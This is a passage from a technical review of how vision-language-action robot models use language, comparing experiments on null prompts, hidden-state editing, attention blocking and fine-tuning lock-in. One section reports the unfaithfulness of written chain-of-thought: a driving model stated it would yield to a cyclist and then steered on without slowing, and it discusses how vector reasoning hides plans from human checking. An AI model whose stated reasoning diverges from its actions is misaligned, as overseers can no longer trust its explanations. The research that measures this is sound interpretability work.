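A replay would do the same, so this adds little to the simulated result. The comparison without injected states is more informative, because the robot, given only the ordinary instruction, reached for the object in its new place. This version of π0.5 could therefore find an object by sight, and the fixed position came from the recorded states.

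### Names that stand for places

Only experiments that don't alter a model's hidden states can show how it normally behaves. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, ran two such tests on π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, all fine-tuned on LIBERO. Both tests used the Object suite, where the target is in the centre of the scene in five tasks and in the top-right corner in the other five.

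In one test, Li told the robot to "pick up the cream cheese" whenever the target was in the centre and to pick up the alphabet soup whenever it was in the corner, whatever the target really was. The real cream cheese and soup were still in the scene, but the models picked up the object in the expected place, with success rates between 86 and 99%. In the other test, Li moved the targets to new places, and all four models failed every time. The gripper went to the target's old position, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

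The models fail this test, which is very close to the one with the cup and the bowl described earlier. "Pick up the cream cheese" describes what they do only as long as the cream cheese stays where it was in training. Li concludes that the models map object names to places and calls this spatial overfitting. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis in its subtitle, which says that "instruction shortcuts" override visual grounding.

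Some models may not rely on names, though. In Grant and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of runs on the Object suite with an empty instruction, so the layout of the scene may be enough to send its arm to the usual place. Li's π0 succeeded in only 28% of runs with an empty instruction, so the words must have contributed in that model.

The arm's movements also depend on the camera images. Shi and colleagues painted over the target object in π0.5's camera images with the colour of the background, and the average success rate over the four LIBERO suites fell by 76 percentage points. When they replaced the object with a coarse mosaic, which obscures what it is but still shows that something is there, the rate fell by 29 points. A black patch over the gripper lowered the rate by only 7 points, so some odd-looking images have little effect on performance. π0.5 apparently depends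 more on whether an object is visible at the expected place than on what the object is.

### Empty, wrong and negated instructions

Even if the arm goes to remembered positions, the instruction might still determine which one. Grant and colleagues tested this with empty instructions, called null prompts. The table gives success rates with the correct instruction and with a null prompt.

| Model | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
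|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 86.4% → 56.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 92% → 58% | not tested | 98% → 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 98% → 48% | 88% → 28% | 94% → 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | not tested | 83% → 67% | 97% → 0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The Goal suite shows the clearest dependence on language. Without an instruction, none of the models did much better than the roughly 10% success rate they would get by always attempting the same one of the suite's ten tasks.

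These results narrow an earlier claim by Grant and colleagues that "vision completely dominates language". Their earlier abstract, based on three models, reported that null prompts did as well as correct ones and that the models read the instruction without using it. In the November text, they claim only that four of the five VLAs give the instruction less weight than the picture whenever the picture is enough to identify the goal. Even this seems slightly strong for π0.5, which lost 59 points on the Object suite.

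A null prompt is also an unfamiliar input, so a model may fail for that reason rather than because it lacks information. With null prompts, SmolVLA failed all 500 runs on the Object suite, while a version trained on another benchmark, MetaWorld, had an 82% success rate on easy tasks. Instructions that name the wrong object avoid this problem because they look normal. Given such instructions, GR00T N1.5 still completed the original task in 50% of runs on the Object suite, but in none on the Goal suite.

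Negation had no useful effect. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 "do not" followed by the task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 runs (96.7%), compared with 26 of 30 for the ordinary instruction. The sample is small, and the training recordings show people carrying out instructions, so the model had little chance to learn how "not" should change a movement. Still, one of the marks of a language-like format is a negation that can attach to any sentence, and here the negation did not carry over to the arm's movements.

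Linear probes on the late layers of all five models identified which kind of prompt the model had received with over 99% accuracy. This distinction is easy because an empty prompt and one that begins with "do not" differ on the surface. The result shows that the late layers carry information about the wording, but not that the model understood it.

### Restoring the goal at the instruction's position

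The same study provides the evidence for a language-based cause. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with an equally long string of function words such as "of" and "the". They then tried to restore the missing goal by editing hidden states in the backbone, usually only at the positions where the instruction would have been.

They edited the states in several ways. One edit replaced the states with their averages from runs with the true instruction. Another added, at each position, the average difference between the true instruction and the filler. The simplest averaged these differences into a single direction and added it at every position. As controls, they used random directions of the same size and edits computed for a different task. The table shows how often the robot completed the chosen task under each model's most successful edit.

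| Model | Filler | True instruction | Filler with edit | Filler with random edit | Filler with another task's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8% | 93% | 91% | 4% | 1% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 92% | 88% | 0% | 1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3% | 91% | 93% | 10% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 2% | 96% | 56% | 3% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | 100% | 27% | 20% | 0% |

The edit worked in four of the five models. In π0.5, even adding a single direction at layer 2 raised success from 8% to 75%. An edit at layer 5 also worked, but early attempts at layers 9 and 13 failed, which suggests that later layers no longer take the goal from those positions. In SmolVLA, a single direction never worked, because each position carried its own part of the signal.

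The injection experiments changed the movement directly, whereas with these edits the action expert still computed the movement from the scene. The edits show that a state in the language part of the network can determine which task the robot performs. But they came from runs of the same task in the same scene, so they restored something the model could already do, and there was no competing instruction. Ten arbitrary codes, one for each familiar task, would be enough to produce the same result.

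### Cutting the route from words to movement

Shi and colleagues instead blocked attention between groups of tokens. They added −∞ to the chosen attention scores before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights zero, so no information can pass directly between those tokens.

They applied the cuts at two stages. In the first, the backbone processes the image and the instruction. In the second, the model generates the movement from the resulting hidden states. The table shows success rates over 200 episodes per suite, with the cuts applied in every layer.

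| Model | What Shi and colleagues blocked | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Nothing | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| π0.5 | Movement stage's access to text | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
| π0.5 | Movement stage's access to the image | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | Exchange between image and text | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | That exchange and access to text | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 71.5% |
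| OpenVLA | Nothing | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| OpenVLA | Movement stage's access to text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | Movement stage's access to the image | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

π0.5 must use the instruction to move, because it chose the right one of ten tasks in the Goal suite 96.5% of the time and could not have done so without the instruction. The instruction may reach the action expert through the image tokens, which can take in information from the text before the action expert reads them. This could explain why π0.5 seems hardly to need language to move. Shi and colleagues instead conclude that the model's direct route from image to action limits the role of language.

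The fourth row supports this. When image and text could not exchange information in the backbone, success on Goal fell to 11.5%, about the chance level, even though the action expert could still read the text directly. Grant and colleagues also had to edit X-VLA's image tokens as well as its instruction tokens to restore a goal, because its encoder spreads the instruction into both. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* found information about the target's location in π0.5's image tokens in the later layers. Image tokens in models of this kind are therefore no longer purely visual, so cutting off the text tokens but not the image tokens doesn't remove the language information.

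When both the exchange and the access to text are blocked, the instruction cannot affect the movement. The success rates in the fifth row therefore estimate what π0.5 can do from the picture alone. They are somewhat higher than those with Grant and colleagues' null prompts, but the suites rank in the same order, with Long highest and Goal lowest. The two methods thus give the same ranking of how much each suite depends on the instruction.

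The results for Long suggest that blocking can lower success for reasons other than the loss of the instruction. Blocking the exchange alone reduced success to zero, but hiding the text as well raised it to 71.5%. Text states that have never been combined with the image seem to mislead the action expert more than having no text at all. Blocking only the instruction tokens lowered π0.5's success by an average of 1.3 points, compared with about 14 points for blocking all the text. The drop to 39.0% on Long therefore probably came mostly from losing formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the text.

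Unlike in π0.5, the image tokens in OpenVLA cannot take in anything from the instruction. Blocking access to the text tokens reduced success to zero in every suite, including those where the image usually identifies the task, so it must have removed more than the instruction. The text tokens had probably also gathered information from the image, which would explain why OpenVLA still completed 44% of the Spatial tasks when it had no direct access to the image during the movement stage. Blocking access to the image in the first stage also reduced success to zero, but this removed the image altogether, so it isn't comparable with the block in π0.5.

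A model with a pathway for language may still not follow a changed instruction. Shi and colleagues replaced the target object's name in instructions from the Long suite. Changing "moka pot" to "frypan" reduced success from 75% to 30%, but other changes made little difference. The models often kept acting as if the instruction hadn't changed.

### Blending two tasks in π0

The codes for tasks would be more language-like if a model could take them apart and recombine them. Li tested this in π0 by averaging the hidden states of the instruction's tokens over 20 demonstrations of a task, separately for each layer and token position. This average, *T*, contained enough information to identify the task. With a blank instruction, π0 completed 28% of the Object tasks, 16% of the Goal tasks and 23% of the Spatial tasks. With *T* added to its hidden states, it completed 94%, 82% and 81%.

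Li then built 20 new tasks from familiar parts. For example, π0 had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and to put the bowl on top of the cabinet, but not to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. π0 succeeded in only 9% of runs on the new tasks, and the other three models succeeded in between 1% and 21%.

To combine two known tasks, Li shifted the hidden states *h* gradually from the first to the second. The formula simplifies to

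*h*′ = *h* + (1 − 2*α*)(*T*₁ − *T*₂),

where *α* rises from 0 to 1 during the run. At the start, the full difference pushes the model towards task 1. Halfway through, the push is zero, and by the end it points towards task 2. This raised π0's success on the new tasks from 9% to 83%.

π0 had separate, reusable skills but could not combine them by itself when the instruction asked for it. When Li gave the model the first task's instruction and switched to the second task's halfway through, without directly editing the hidden states, it succeeded in 69% of runs.

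It is less clear that the recombined parts stand for objects. In four of the new tasks, Li changed which objects stood where. In one, orange juice took the wine bottle's place, and the bottle moved to where the cream cheese had been. Li used the states and word embeddings from a task about the wine bottle, and the arm went to the bottle's old place and picked up the orange juice. The model succeeded 85% of the time on average across the four tasks by going to where it remembered a different object being. The recombined parts were apparently closer to "go to this place, then to that one" than to "cream cheese" and "cabinet".

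Li also converted the averaged states back into text by choosing the vocabulary entry closest to each. The results were mostly unreadable strings, with an occasional fitting word such as "black" or "stove". π0 still had a 68% success rate on the Spatial suite when given the strings from the third layer as instructions. It evidently doesn't need a meaningful sentence to identify a familiar task, although the few fitting words may have helped.

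### Is narrow fine-tuning the cause?

Most of these models had learned their final skills from a few dozen recordings per task, often with the same objects in the same places. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that such narrow fine-tuning causes the failure, which they call lock-in. They distinguish two forms. In concept lock-in, the robot keeps going for the object it was trained on, such as bread when the instruction says "apple". In spatial lock-in, it keeps going to the place it was trained on, such as reaching for the cup on the right when the instruction says "left".

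Huang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on single skills, with 80 to 100 demonstrations each, and attributed concept lock-in to the visual encoder. Developers often limit changes to the language model during fine-tuning but let the encoder change freely. If the encoder drifts, its output may no longer match the words. The researchers therefore added a penalty for moving the encoder's weights away from their pretrained values.

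For spatial lock-in, they used a method that runs the model with two instructions at once. If *v*⁻ is the movement direction predicted for the trained instruction and *v*⁺ the one for the new instruction, the robot uses

*v* = *v*⁻ + *w*(*v*⁺ − *v*⁻).

Suppose a model trained only on the right cup predicts a movement of 10 mm to the right for "right cup" and 8 mm to the right for "left cup". The new instruction changes the prediction by only 2 mm, so the robot still moves right. Multiplying that change by *w* = 8 moves the prediction to 10 − 16 = −6, or 6 mm to the left. The method amplifies the effect of the new words, so it can't help if they have no effect.

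The table shows successes out of 20 for instructions that differed from the one used in training. RETAIN is an existing method that averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

| Trained instruction → new instruction | RETAIN | Both measures | Without the encoder penalty | Without amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue block on green → green block on blue | 6 | 19 | 7 | 18 |
| Bread on plate → apple or carrot on plate | 3 | 17 | 2 | 15 |
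| Right cup to box → left cup to box | 2 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Open lower microwave → open upper one | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The block task is a physical version of the contrast between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". After seeing only one order during fine-tuning, a model with a protected encoder reversed the roles correctly in 18 of 20 runs, even without amplification. This is good behavioural evidence that word order can control the movement, although a model could succeed just by following the rule "grasp the block named first".

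Grant and colleagues instead place the fault in the action pathway, because their probes could still identify the prompt in the late layers. But identifying which kind of prompt a model received is weak evidence that its encoder still connects "green" with the green block. Huang and colleagues changed the encoder's training and saw the behaviour change, which is more direct evidence that the fault lies in the encoder, at least for objects and colours. Protecting the encoder alone never solved the spatial cases.

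Grant and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 episodes of the Goal suite, and injection overrode the instruction in all 54 episodes each time. This is weak evidence against the lock-in account, because all three datasets covered the same ten tasks, so they differed far more in size than in variety, and because replaying states from the last layers should work in any competent model. Grant and colleagues predict that more varied data would make the models harder to override.

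### Teaching a model that the words matter

More recordings of the same kind don't train a model to use the instruction. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains this with conditional mutual information, *I*(*a*; *ℓ* | *o*), which measures how much the instruction *ℓ* reveals about the action *a* beyond what the observation *o* already reveals. If every picture of a chest of drawers comes with the task of opening a drawer, the instruction is redundant and this quantity is zero.

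They derive a lower bound for it from simple commands *c*, such as "turn left":

*I*(*a*; *ℓ* | *o*) ≥ *H*(*c* | *o*) − *H*(*c* | *ℓ*, *o*),

where *H* is uncertainty in bits. If the robot always turns left at a certain junction, seeing the junction leaves no uncertainty about the command, so the bound is zero. If the recordings contain four equally common commands for the same view, the first term is 2 bits. If each instruction fits only one command, the second term is zero, and the instruction is worth at least 2 bits.

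CAST creates this variety artificially. For moments in existing recordings where the robot could have done something else, a vision-language model writes an alternative instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table", and the simple command that would begin to carry it out. A small separate network, trained to follow only simple commands, turns the command into a plausible movement. The training data then contain several instructions for the same picture, each with a different movement.

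Glossop and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot with 27 instructions in three indoor and outdoor environments. They report a 27% improvement over the same kind of model trained without the added labels and say the success rate doubled, so the 27% is presumably in percentage points. The gain was also 27% on a robot arm picking an object from among distractors. The arm tests covered only a narrow set of tasks, and the added movements are short, so a model is never trained on how the alternative task ends. But the gains required no new recordings, which supports the view that models ignore instructions partly because their training data made the words redundant.

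## Robots that write out plans and reasoning in words

Some robot systems write sentences such as "pick up the mug" as they work, and people can read these without a probe or an autoencoder. Training a VLA to write such sentences tends to improve its movements, and sentences that serve as commands or memory clearly affect what the robot does. The reasoning that a VLA writes just before it moves is a less reliable guide to its behavior. In one test of a reasoning VLA, deleting that reasoning or replacing it with gibberish did not measurably change the success rate.

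### Three designs

Suppose someone asks a robot to put a dirty mug in the sink. In the oldest design, a language model picks from a fixed list of skills, each with a short name and its own trained controller. It might choose "find a mug", "pick up the mug", "go to the sink" and "put down the mug". The controllers carry out one skill at a time and never receive the original request.

A single VLA can take in the camera picture and the request, write "pick up the mug", and then generate the next second or so of movement. Some VLAs write several sentences first, for example that the mug is left of the plate and the gripper is open. The part of the network that computes the movement can use these sentences, but it can also use the picture and the request, so it may not need the sentences.

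In the newest design, a general-purpose model such as Claude operates the robot through software, much as it would operate a web browser. The model receives a picture, writes a description of it and a plan, and sends a command, such as a line of code that moves the gripper 5 centimetres forward. The software returns a new picture, and the model repeats these steps until the task is done, such as putting a mug in the sink.

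Google's SayCan (2022) is the best-known early system with a list of skills. A language model can tell which step would make sense next, but not whether the robot could carry it out from where it is. SayCan therefore scored each skill by

*p*(name of the skill | request and steps so far) × *p*(the skill succeeds | current scene).

Suppose the mug is in another room. The language model gives "pick up the mug" a probability of 0.6 and "find a mug" 0.3, while a network trained on the robot's experience estimates their chances of success at 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each pair gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a mug first. Inner Monologue, another Google system from 2022, added written feedback to the language model's prompt, such as whether the last skill had worked. If the mug slipped out of the gripper, the model could choose "pick up the mug" again.

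In 2024, Michał Zawalski and colleagues used a method called embodied chain-of-thought to train a VLA to write the text itself, describing the scene, a plan and the next subtask before each action. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting this text once per run, based on human feedback, raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. But writing the text slows such models to 0.3 to 0.5 decisions a second, compared with 3 to 4 for the same design without it, according to *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026).

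### Written commands for a VLA

In many newer systems, a planner writes instructions and a VLA carries them out. In π0.7, a high-level version of the model writes subtasks such as "open the fridge door". Ai and colleagues randomly left parts of the prompt out during training, so the VLA can also work without this text. A person can take over from the planner and coach the robot step by step, as the developers did to get a sweet potato into an air fryer. The developers can then train the planner on the recorded coaching so that it gives the same instructions by itself.

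Subtask names are often too coarse to tell a robot how to move. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training VLAs on more varied commands. Some name a subtask ("reach for the carrot") or a simple motion ("move left"). Others use pixel coordinates, for example to specify where in the image to grasp an object. The researchers used other AI models to expand 38,000 ordinary task labels into nearly 2 million commands. If the VLA has never learned the name of an unusual mug, the planner can give its coordinates instead.

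The planner writes a short explanation and a command, and the VLA follows the command for five time steps before the planner writes again. On a real arm, this worked better than earlier reasoning VLAs and earlier systems with separate planners. The VLA receives the command and the camera image but not the explanation, so the explanation can affect the movement only through the command. The planner learned to write explanations from examples that Gemini generated afterward from the start of each recorded subtask. An explanation may therefore be a plausible justification rather than the basis for the planner's choice.

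### Learning to write compared with writing

Text could help a VLA by improving the backbone's hidden states as the model learns to write it, and by giving the action expert the finished sentences as an extra input. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, writes thoughts in ordinary language before it moves, but few outsiders can retrain or modify it to separate the two effects. An earlier test ran π0.5 without its subtask text, although π0.5 had learned to rely on that text.

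Lu, You and colleagues (not the group that trained the 66 probes on OpenVLA) separated the two effects by training three versions of the same model on each of several benchmarks. One learned only to move, and another also learned to write reasoning, which its action expert had access to. The third, TacitVLA, learned to write the same reasoning, but an attention mask hid it from the action expert. The table gives success rates, except for driving, which has a score for each simulated scene.

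| Test | No reasoning | Expert reads the reasoning | Reasoning hidden from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| RoboMME, counting tasks | 79.0% | 86.7% | 89.5% |
| RMBench, button pressing | 7.7% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Simulated driving | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |

LIBERO-Plus consists of LIBERO tasks with changes to, for example, the lighting or the robot's starting position. TacitVLA writes nothing when it runs on these tasks, yet it scored about five points higher than the version that wasn't trained to write. The benefit must have come from the hidden states that this training shaped. This is good evidence that learning to produce language can help a robot move, although it doesn't show that the hidden states became more word-like. The researchers repeated the evaluations but not most of the training, so differences of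 a point or two mean little.

In the button task, the robot has to press a button a set number of times, and the current picture doesn't show how many presses it has already made. Both reasoning models kept a written list of completed subtasks and read it before each movement. Without the list, the model almost always failed. The action expert needed the sentences from earlier steps but not the one for the current step.

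Because TacitVLA's current movement doesn't depend on the new sentence, the model can write it while the arm is moving. The delay before each movement is then

*T*(action) + max(0, *T*(writing) − *T*(movement)).

In the counting tasks, the model took 127 milliseconds to compute a movement and 93 to write the next entry, and the arm took 800 to carry out the movement. If the model writes while the arm is moving, the delay is only the 127 milliseconds needed to compute the movement, compared with 220 if it writes first. On LIBERO, writing first raised the delay from 147 to 495 milliseconds. The arm uses up its five planned commands in 250 milliseconds, so it would have to stop and wait.

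### Editing the reasoning

TacitVLA shows that an action expert can work without the current reasoning, but a model that has learned to read its reasoning might still depend on it. Trinh and colleagues tested this by editing the few sentences that DeepThinkVLA writes before every ten movement commands. They replaced each object name with another, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran each combination 600 times on LIBERO's Goal suite and counted a run as successful if the robot completed the original task.

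| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last row, only the reasoning still named the right goal, and it raised success by 47.8 percentage points, so the model must use object names in its reasoning to choose what to do. Success was still 38 points below normal, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 before the test. Either the instruction also influences the model directly, or the conflict between the two texts itself lowers success. In an earlier run, swapping names in the reasoning lowered success by 19 points on Goal but only 3 to 6 on the other suites, which is similar to the contrast with null prompts.

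Trinh and colleagues also cite a test on GraspVLA in which researchers paired the model's reasoning with an instruction for a different task. The robot completed the task described in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never the one in the instruction.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, got a very different result when they tested DeepThinkVLA. In 100 LIBERO-Plus episodes, the model succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. Reversing one kind of statement at a time, such as by changing "grasp" to "release", produced success rates of 87% to 91%. The edits changed the gripper command in about a fifth to a quarter of cases, but reversing the intended action changed it less often than gibberish did.

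With only 100 episodes, the test could have missed a real effect of up to about 10 points. The two studies also used different tasks. The losses Trinh and colleagues report average about 8 points over the four suites, which is only slightly outside the range consistent with Karnik and colleagues' data for changed object names. DeepThinkVLA most likely uses the nouns in its reasoning to choose a task when the image alone doesn't determine it, and makes little use of the rest. Karnik and colleagues summarise the earlier experiments similarly, saying that the model's actions were sensitive to object names but not to spatial terms or the order of steps.

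### When the plan and the movement disagree

*Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a written plan and the physical result of the robot's actions the "embodied CoT (chain of thought) faithfulness gap". Karnik and colleagues measured it by searching DeepThinkVLA's reasoning for stated intentions to grasp or release something. During the next ten commands, the gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. The 9.0% probably understates how well the model follows its reasoning, because the model may write "grasp the bowl" well before the gripper reaches it. Even when the gripper did move, it moved as stated only 37.5% of the time.

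A second model then steered the writing towards true statements. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, while task success stayed at about 78%.

The same method had more effect on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA. In one scene, the car was turning left at a yellow arrow, but the model's reasoning mentioned the green light for traffic going straight on. When the researchers substituted a correct description, the planned path changed from driving on to braking. Over 888 simulated drives, steering the reasoning reduced the car's greatest distance from the human driver's path from an average of 28.0 metres to 26.4. Collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7% in the 300 drives where the original model had strayed furthest, but the drop over all the drives could have been due to chance.

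Picking drives because the original model did badly on them tends to make any second attempt look better. However, choosing the best of four pieces of reasoning did not reduce collisions on the same 300 drives, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Alpamayo's text seems to influence its driving. It isn't clear why DeepThinkVLA's text has so little effect, since its developers also used reinforcement learning to link its actions to its reasoning.

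Even Alpamayo's written reasoning is only loosely linked to its driving. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned the hazard appropriately in 16.9% of cases and planned a suitable path in 15.4%, but did both, with the path following from the reasoning, in only 4.6%. In one scene, it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist but then steered without slowing down. Another model wrote that it should slow down but sped up.

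The researchers then trained their own driving model with rewards for consistency between the scene, the reasoning and the path. On about 20,000 ordinary scenes, a judging model rated 61.4% of its outputs fully consistent, compared with 43.4% after training only for accurate paths. On the hazard test, 7.6% of its responses were both suitable and consistent. That is about five scenes, compared with three for Alpamayo, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Foutter and colleagues also point out that consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A model could choose its path from the picture alone and still learn to write a matching explanation.

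*ARC* (2026) offers a possible reason for such gaps. In a model trained with embodied chain-of-thought or subtask text, the action expert directed most of its attention to the image and little to the words. The model could satisfy both training objectives by writing good text and predicting movements from the image. Text that spelled out the cause and intended effect of the next movement received much more attention. This kind of text gives the expert information specific to the movement it has to compute, although attention alone doesn't prove that the words changed the movement.

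### Reasoning without words

Some developers keep the intermediate steps but leave out the words to save time. *Reasoning in the Dark* (2025) describes the basic technique. Normally, a model converts its last hidden state *h* into a word, and that word's embedding becomes the next input. In hidden-vector reasoning, *h* itself becomes the next input.

Each token Llama 2 writes is one of 32,000, so it can carry at most log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits. A hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so it could also hold an exact distance, or two possible routes to the mug at once. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) uses such vectors for both verbal and visual reasoning, partly because continuous vectors suit continuous movements better than separate tokens do. In *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026), one model writes out its reasoning in full, another learns to compress it into a few vectors, and a third computes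 the movement from them. The vectors are designed to be turned back into text.

When vectors replace written reasoning, an observer can no longer check a sentence such as "the mug is in the gripper" against the camera image, or correct it before the arm moves. Translating the vectors back into text restores only part of this ability. As with a probe, the translation may show what the vectors contain but not what the action model uses, and a fluent translation may omit the exact distance that determines where the arm goes. Researchers could apply the logit lens to see whether the vectors lie close to fitting words, then change one vector and see whether the arm moves differently.

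How much this matters depends on how useful the text was. With DeepThinkVLA, the text an observer would lose was a fairly poor guide to the gripper's behavior. TacitVLA offers a compromise, because it can write an explanation during the movement without slowing the robot down. The explanation and the movement come from the same backbone, but the explanation can't have caused the movement, which was already under way.

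### General-purpose models as robot operators

In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), Isola compares a general-purpose model controlling a robot to a puppeteer. Such a model could use any robot with an internet connection as a tool, without special training or new hardware. Isola still considers these systems much less capable than dedicated ones and names delays and unreliability as the main limits.

In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested its own and other companies' models on a range of simulated robots and one real one. The results depended as much on the control interface as on the model. Models that had to control an arm directly, by writing seven numbers for each movement, completed 0 to 5.5% of LIBERO tasks. The researchers paused the simulator while the models were thinking. Without that pause, controlling a legged robot's joints would take about 83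 decisions a second, but the models made fewer than one every two seconds.

Spatial detail was a major obstacle. The researchers let the models move a cursor over the picture to identify the object at any point and its distance. This raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Depth maps, which contain similar information for the whole picture, made little difference. Older Claude models did better with a written description of the scene than with the picture, while newer ones did slightly worse with the description. Longer written reasoning rarely helped. The main exception was Mythos Preview on navigation tasks with a robot dog, where its score ranged from 40 to 54 out of 100 depending on the reasoning setting.

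The models did much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a VLA, and could accept, change or replace each movement it proposed. Yet every combination did worse on the standard tasks than MolmoAct alone, often because the supervisor rejected good movements. The strongest models had some success on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed. *MAESTRO* gives a vision-language model a wider choice of tools, including depth estimation, object detection and trained robot controllers. The model can then leave precise movement to a controller and use words to decide what to do next.

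Progress has been fast. Ilie, Freeman and Troy recall that in August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to a robot dog by itself. Opus 4.7 later completed every step that a human team had managed, at least ten times faster, though Benzinga reports that it still struggled to guide a beach ball precisely. GPT-6 Astra is newer, but it makes decisions slowly, so it would suit tasks like moving a mug on a table rather than catching one. Connecting models to equipment is also becoming easier. Fortune (2026) reported in August on a standard interface from Anthropic meant to connect any model to scientific instruments.

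These systems leave a readable record of every command, and the commands cause the robot's movements, but the reasoning behind them can still be wrong about the world. In one of Berman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was steering a real robot dog with a crosshair in the middle of its camera view. It wrote that a small trash can was left of the crosshair and therefore out of the way, then walked the robot straight into it. The dog caught a leg in the can and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot.

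## Generalisation to new wordings, layouts, tasks and robot bodies

Someone who knows the words "cup", "plate", "left" and "push" can follow "push the plate to the left of the cup" without having heard the sentence before. If a robot model reuses language-like parts, it should handle new combinations of objects, properties, relations and verbs that it already knows. The best models now do this fairly often, but they still do worse on new combinations than on familiar tasks, and much worse on kinds of object missing from their robot data. Describing movements in ordinary words during training helps, and so does more varied data.

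### What each kind of novelty tests

| What is new | Example | What success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or language | "Grab the soup" instead of "pick up the soup" | Shared geometry: instructions with the same meaning have similar hidden states |
| Kind of object | A peach, after training with apples | Word alignment: the image states lie close to the right word |
| Layout | The soup on the left instead of the right | Combinatorial structure: the object is separate from its place |
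| Combination of known parts | Cream cheese on the cabinet, after practice with each separately | Combinatorial structure: the model can rearrange the parts |
| Robot body | A longer arm or another gripper | Shared geometry for movements: the model groups them by their effect |

These tests give only indirect evidence about a model's internal representations. If a model's output doesn't depend on the instruction, rewording the instruction won't affect its performance. A robot may also fail a new task because it drops the object, even if the model represented the task correctly.

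The best-known early support for the prediction is Google's 2023 paper "RT-2: Vision-Language-Action Models Transfer Web Knowledge to Robotic Control". In one demonstration, a robot told to pick up the extinct animal chose a toy dinosaur. Robot recordings don't teach what "extinct" means, so that knowledge must have come from the web. The grasp, however, was ordinary. Ai and colleagues make the same distinction in their paper on π0.7, writing that earlier models could reach for an object with an unfamiliar name but could not perform new tasks.

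### Familiar tasks with changes

The standard LIBERO benchmark tests a model on the tasks it trained on, with the objects moved so little that people can barely see the difference. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instructions, the task, or the background. Models with success rates over 90% on the standard tasks fell to as low as 0%, mainly when the objects' positions or the task changed.

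OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object had moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4. The simulator normally measures in metres, so 0.2 would be 20 centimetres, which is a large shift on a tabletop. When positions changed in the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did.

The failures fit the position-bound movements described earlier. When Zhou and colleagues put alphabet soup where the salad dressing usually stood, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed on nothing. The arm also fetched the dressing when the instruction was "xxx". In a direct test of recombination, the model could put the bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but it consistently failed when told to do both. This is only one example, and because a recording of a single task ends when that task is complete,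 the model may never have learned to continue to a second task.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for three of them and the average drop across all ten, in percentage points.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% | |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62 |
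| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60 |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 40 |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 30 |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% | 30 |
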